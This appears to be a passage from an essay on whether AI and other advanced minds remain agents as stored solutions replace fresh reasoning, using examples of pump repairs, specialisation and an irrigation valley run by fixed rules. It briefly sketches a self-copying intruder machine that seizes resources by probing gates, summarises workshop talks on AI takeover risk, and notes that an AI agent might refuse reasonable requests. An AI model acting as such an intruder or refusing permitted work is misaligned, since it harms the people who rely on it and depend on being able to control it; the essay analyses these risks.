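Some trends could make complete agents less common in a society of advanced minds. The argument depends on the difference between direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation works out a solution afresh by search or planning. Amortised optimisation reuses a solution that earlier search or learning produced, which spreads the original computation over many uses. Someone with a dripping tap optimises directly if she studies how taps work to figure out a repair, and relies on amortised optimisation if she copies the repair from a video.

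The argument assumes that no single mind rules, that computing, storage and communication become far cheaper, and that minds can exchange or merge parts of themselves while remaining partly distinct. One mind could then copy a skill from another, much as people now copy a file.

Suppose working out how to repair a certain pump takes 100 units of computing. Once the answer exists, finding it takes 5 units of communication and adapting it takes 10 of computing, so each reuse saves 85 units. If storing the answer and keeping it readable takes 20 units a month, it is worth keeping even if it is reused only once every four months.

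As a civilisation learns more, it should be able to look up more of its answers instead of searching for new ones. We can picture the problems it has solved as the inside of a ball and the ones it is working on as the surface. If the radius grows from 10 to 100, the surface becomes 100 times as large and the volume 1,000 times. The amount of searching still grows, but it makes up a smaller share of the whole. Searching would remain common at the edges of the civilisation, since a probe that lands in another galaxy can't wait millions of years for a reply.

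Stored answers need upkeep, like buildings and machines. Many websites from the 1990s no longer work because software and formats have changed, although their files could in principle last forever. A civilisation with a very large store of answers might spend all its effort maintaining it and stop learning. Growth ends in a similar way in a standard economic model, when new investment only replaces what wears out.

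How far stored answers replace fresh reasoning depends on whether computing or communication becomes more efficient. If computing became 100 times more efficient and communication didn't, solving the pump problem afresh would take 1 unit, while finding and adapting the old solution would take 5.1. Minds would then work almost everything out again. Rapid change would also make stored answers less useful. If new pump designs made the answer obsolete every month, someone would have to use another 100 units each time to solve the problem, and storing the answer would save resources only if there were at least two repairs a month.

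The picture of the ball also shows the number of problems rather than the effort they take, so fresh search could be rare and still use most of the civilisation's computing. If only one problem in 1,000 is new, but it takes 100,000 units of computing while each of the others takes 15, the new problem uses 87% of the total.

### How agency could move up a level

Humans evolved without shops, schools or repair services, so each person had to be able to find food, explore, learn and plan. By this argument, if minds that use stored solutions can easily get abilities from one another, they gain by specialising, just as people in rich countries gain by not growing their own wheat. Self-sufficient minds would then become rare.

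But an agent doesn't have to be self-sufficient. A surgeon who couldn't survive a week in a forest still chooses her actions for their effects. The owner of the dripping tap does too when she picks the video most likely to help her stop the drip. A society of specialists who look everything up could contain as many agents as ours does.

Better communication may also make minds larger instead of more specialised. The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of companies by comparing the cost of buying a service with the cost of organising it inside the company. Better communication lowers both costs. Companies and states have grown, even though the telephone and the internet made it easier to hire contractors. Some work, such as making an original discovery, is hard to buy from outside because nobody can specify it in advance or check the result.

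Splitting into specialised minds may have the same result as merging into one. A liver cell has lost the ability to live on its own and depends on other cells for almost everything, but it is part of a body that feeds itself and reproduces as a single organism. Minds that depended on one another as closely might likewise form a larger agent, even if none of them was still an agent itself. The speed of light would limit the larger agent's size, but it could still span the inner solar system if its parts could wait between a few minutes and a few hours for an answer.

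This is possible, but close connections don't by themselves make one agent. Cars in a traffic jam move in step without pursuing anything together. The three judges knew how the others had voted, and faster communication wouldn't have helped them, because their problem was disagreement. Cells in a body share nearly all their genes, which gives them a common interest in the body's reproduction. Separate minds may have no such common interest. They could try to merge their goals by contract, but as the castaways showed, they may not find terms that suit them all.

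Trade-offs could also help keep a society from turning into a single agent. If one type of mind became very common, others could gain by exploiting its weaknesses, so a mixture of types might be stable. This works only if every type has some weakness, which means that even an enormous mind would have to be worse at some things to be better at others. With enough resources, the weaknesses might become too small to exploit, and nobody knows how large a mind would have to be for that.

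Evans and colleagues are confident that intelligence will stay plural. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solve hard problems partly by simulating debates between different points of view. But one person can also argue with herself, so the finding fits a single mind as well as a society. Their case is stronger as advice to build institutions in which AI systems with different roles check each other, such as a labour department's system that audits a company's hiring program. The conflict between, say, cheap hiring and fair hiring then remains visible as a conflict between two institutions.

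If the parts did merge, the larger agent would settle such conflicts within itself, but it might not settle them in its parts' favour, just as a body routinely lets its skin cells die.

### No agent at any level

A society with no agents at all could be a valley that runs on stored solutions, where nothing selects an action because of its consequences. Sluice gates let water onto the fields whenever the soil is dry, the rest of the river drives a turbine, and machines replace worn parts on a timetable.

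Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". As long as everything goes as expected, nobody needs a new plan, so the valley could run smoothly for centuries. It could even cope with changes its rules cover, such as a dry week.

Then a landslide shifts the river, and opening the gates now washes soil off the fields without wetting what remains. Because that soil stays dry, the rule keeps the gates open. To stop the damage, something has to detect that opening the gates has a different effect and change the rule. Anything that does this passes the causal test for agency, like the thermostat that checked each morning which signal warmed the room. By that test, a valley that can repair its own rules after such a change contains an agent.

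If there were thousands of valleys with slightly different rules, and machines copied the rules of whichever valleys survived, the rules would improve without any valley planning ahead. But many valleys would be lost, and this blind process as a whole might count as an agent for the same reason that a training process does.

Scarcity creates a separate problem. Most summers there is enough water for everything, but one year the river carries only 10 units when the fields need 8 and the turbine needs 6. If the rule puts the fields first, the turbine gets 2. If it divides the water in proportion to need, the fields get 5.7 and the turbine gets 4.3. The fields' share is then wasted if the crops die with less than 7. Either way, whoever wrote the rule settled the trade-off in advance, perhaps without foreseeing such a summer.

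If nothing in the valley can care about crops or electricity, the shortage harms nobody, but the valley isn't good for anybody either. If its inhabitants are like Mara after her operation, able to hope but not choose, they have to live with a division that none of them can change.

The valley also can't adapt its defences to an intruder. Suppose an agent arrives from outside, a machine that pumps water for its own purposes and builds copies of itself. If it starts with 0.01 units of water and doubles its share every month, after ten months it could use 10.24 units, more than the whole river in the dry year. The valley's builders may have left fences and locks that will stop the kinds of intruder they foresaw. But the machine can try one gate after another until it finds a weak one, and a defence that changed its methods in response would itself be an agent.

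Distance or an unbreakable wall might protect the valley for a long time. Without either, it needs guards who can adapt. Even societies of agents may find it difficult to protect themselves. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises talks from a July 2025 workshop about life after artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that copy themselves and consume resources as fast as they can. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens, while Liam Patell used a game-theoretic model to show that citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed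 an especially plausible path on which people's interests are respected.

At the same workshop, Beatrice Erkers described a future in which AI systems remain tools. This future depends on people and governments coordinating to limit AI agents, so it lacks only artificial agents. That makes it much easier to defend than the valley.

### Leaving the choices to people

Some people want that kind of future even if AI agents would do exactly what we asked. They fear that superhuman agents would leave us with nothing to invent or discover. It matters, in their view, who makes a discovery, and people lose something when a perfect agent makes discoveries for them that they would keep if they made those discoveries themselves with a perfect tool. They therefore think AI should extend human thinking and leave us to decide what to pursue.

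The argument about decisions is stronger than the one about discovery. If a superhuman tool gives a mathematician a proof, she hasn't discovered it herself, even though the tool has no goals. To keep the pleasure of discovery, she has to avoid asking for the proof, which she could also do with an obedient agent. But an agent that acts for her all day makes many small decisions she never sees, while a tool that only answers questions leaves those decisions to her.

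Leaving decisions with people also leaves power with whoever controls the tools. A tyrant can use a tool with no goals as easily as anyone else can. An AI agent might refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also refuse a reasonable request, and its makers would have to decide in advance which requests to rule out. Evans and colleagues would rather divide power among many humans and AI systems than trust either humans or AI systems to hold it alone.

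There may also be too many decisions for people to make themselves. If an economy run by tools had to make a million allocations a day, one person spending a second on each would need more than eleven days. People would have to write general rules and check a sample of the results. The people who write a rule putting hospitals before factories have settled that trade-off. But if the rule doesn't cover two hospitals that need the same generator, the planning program will settle it for them, as the executors had to do with the house.
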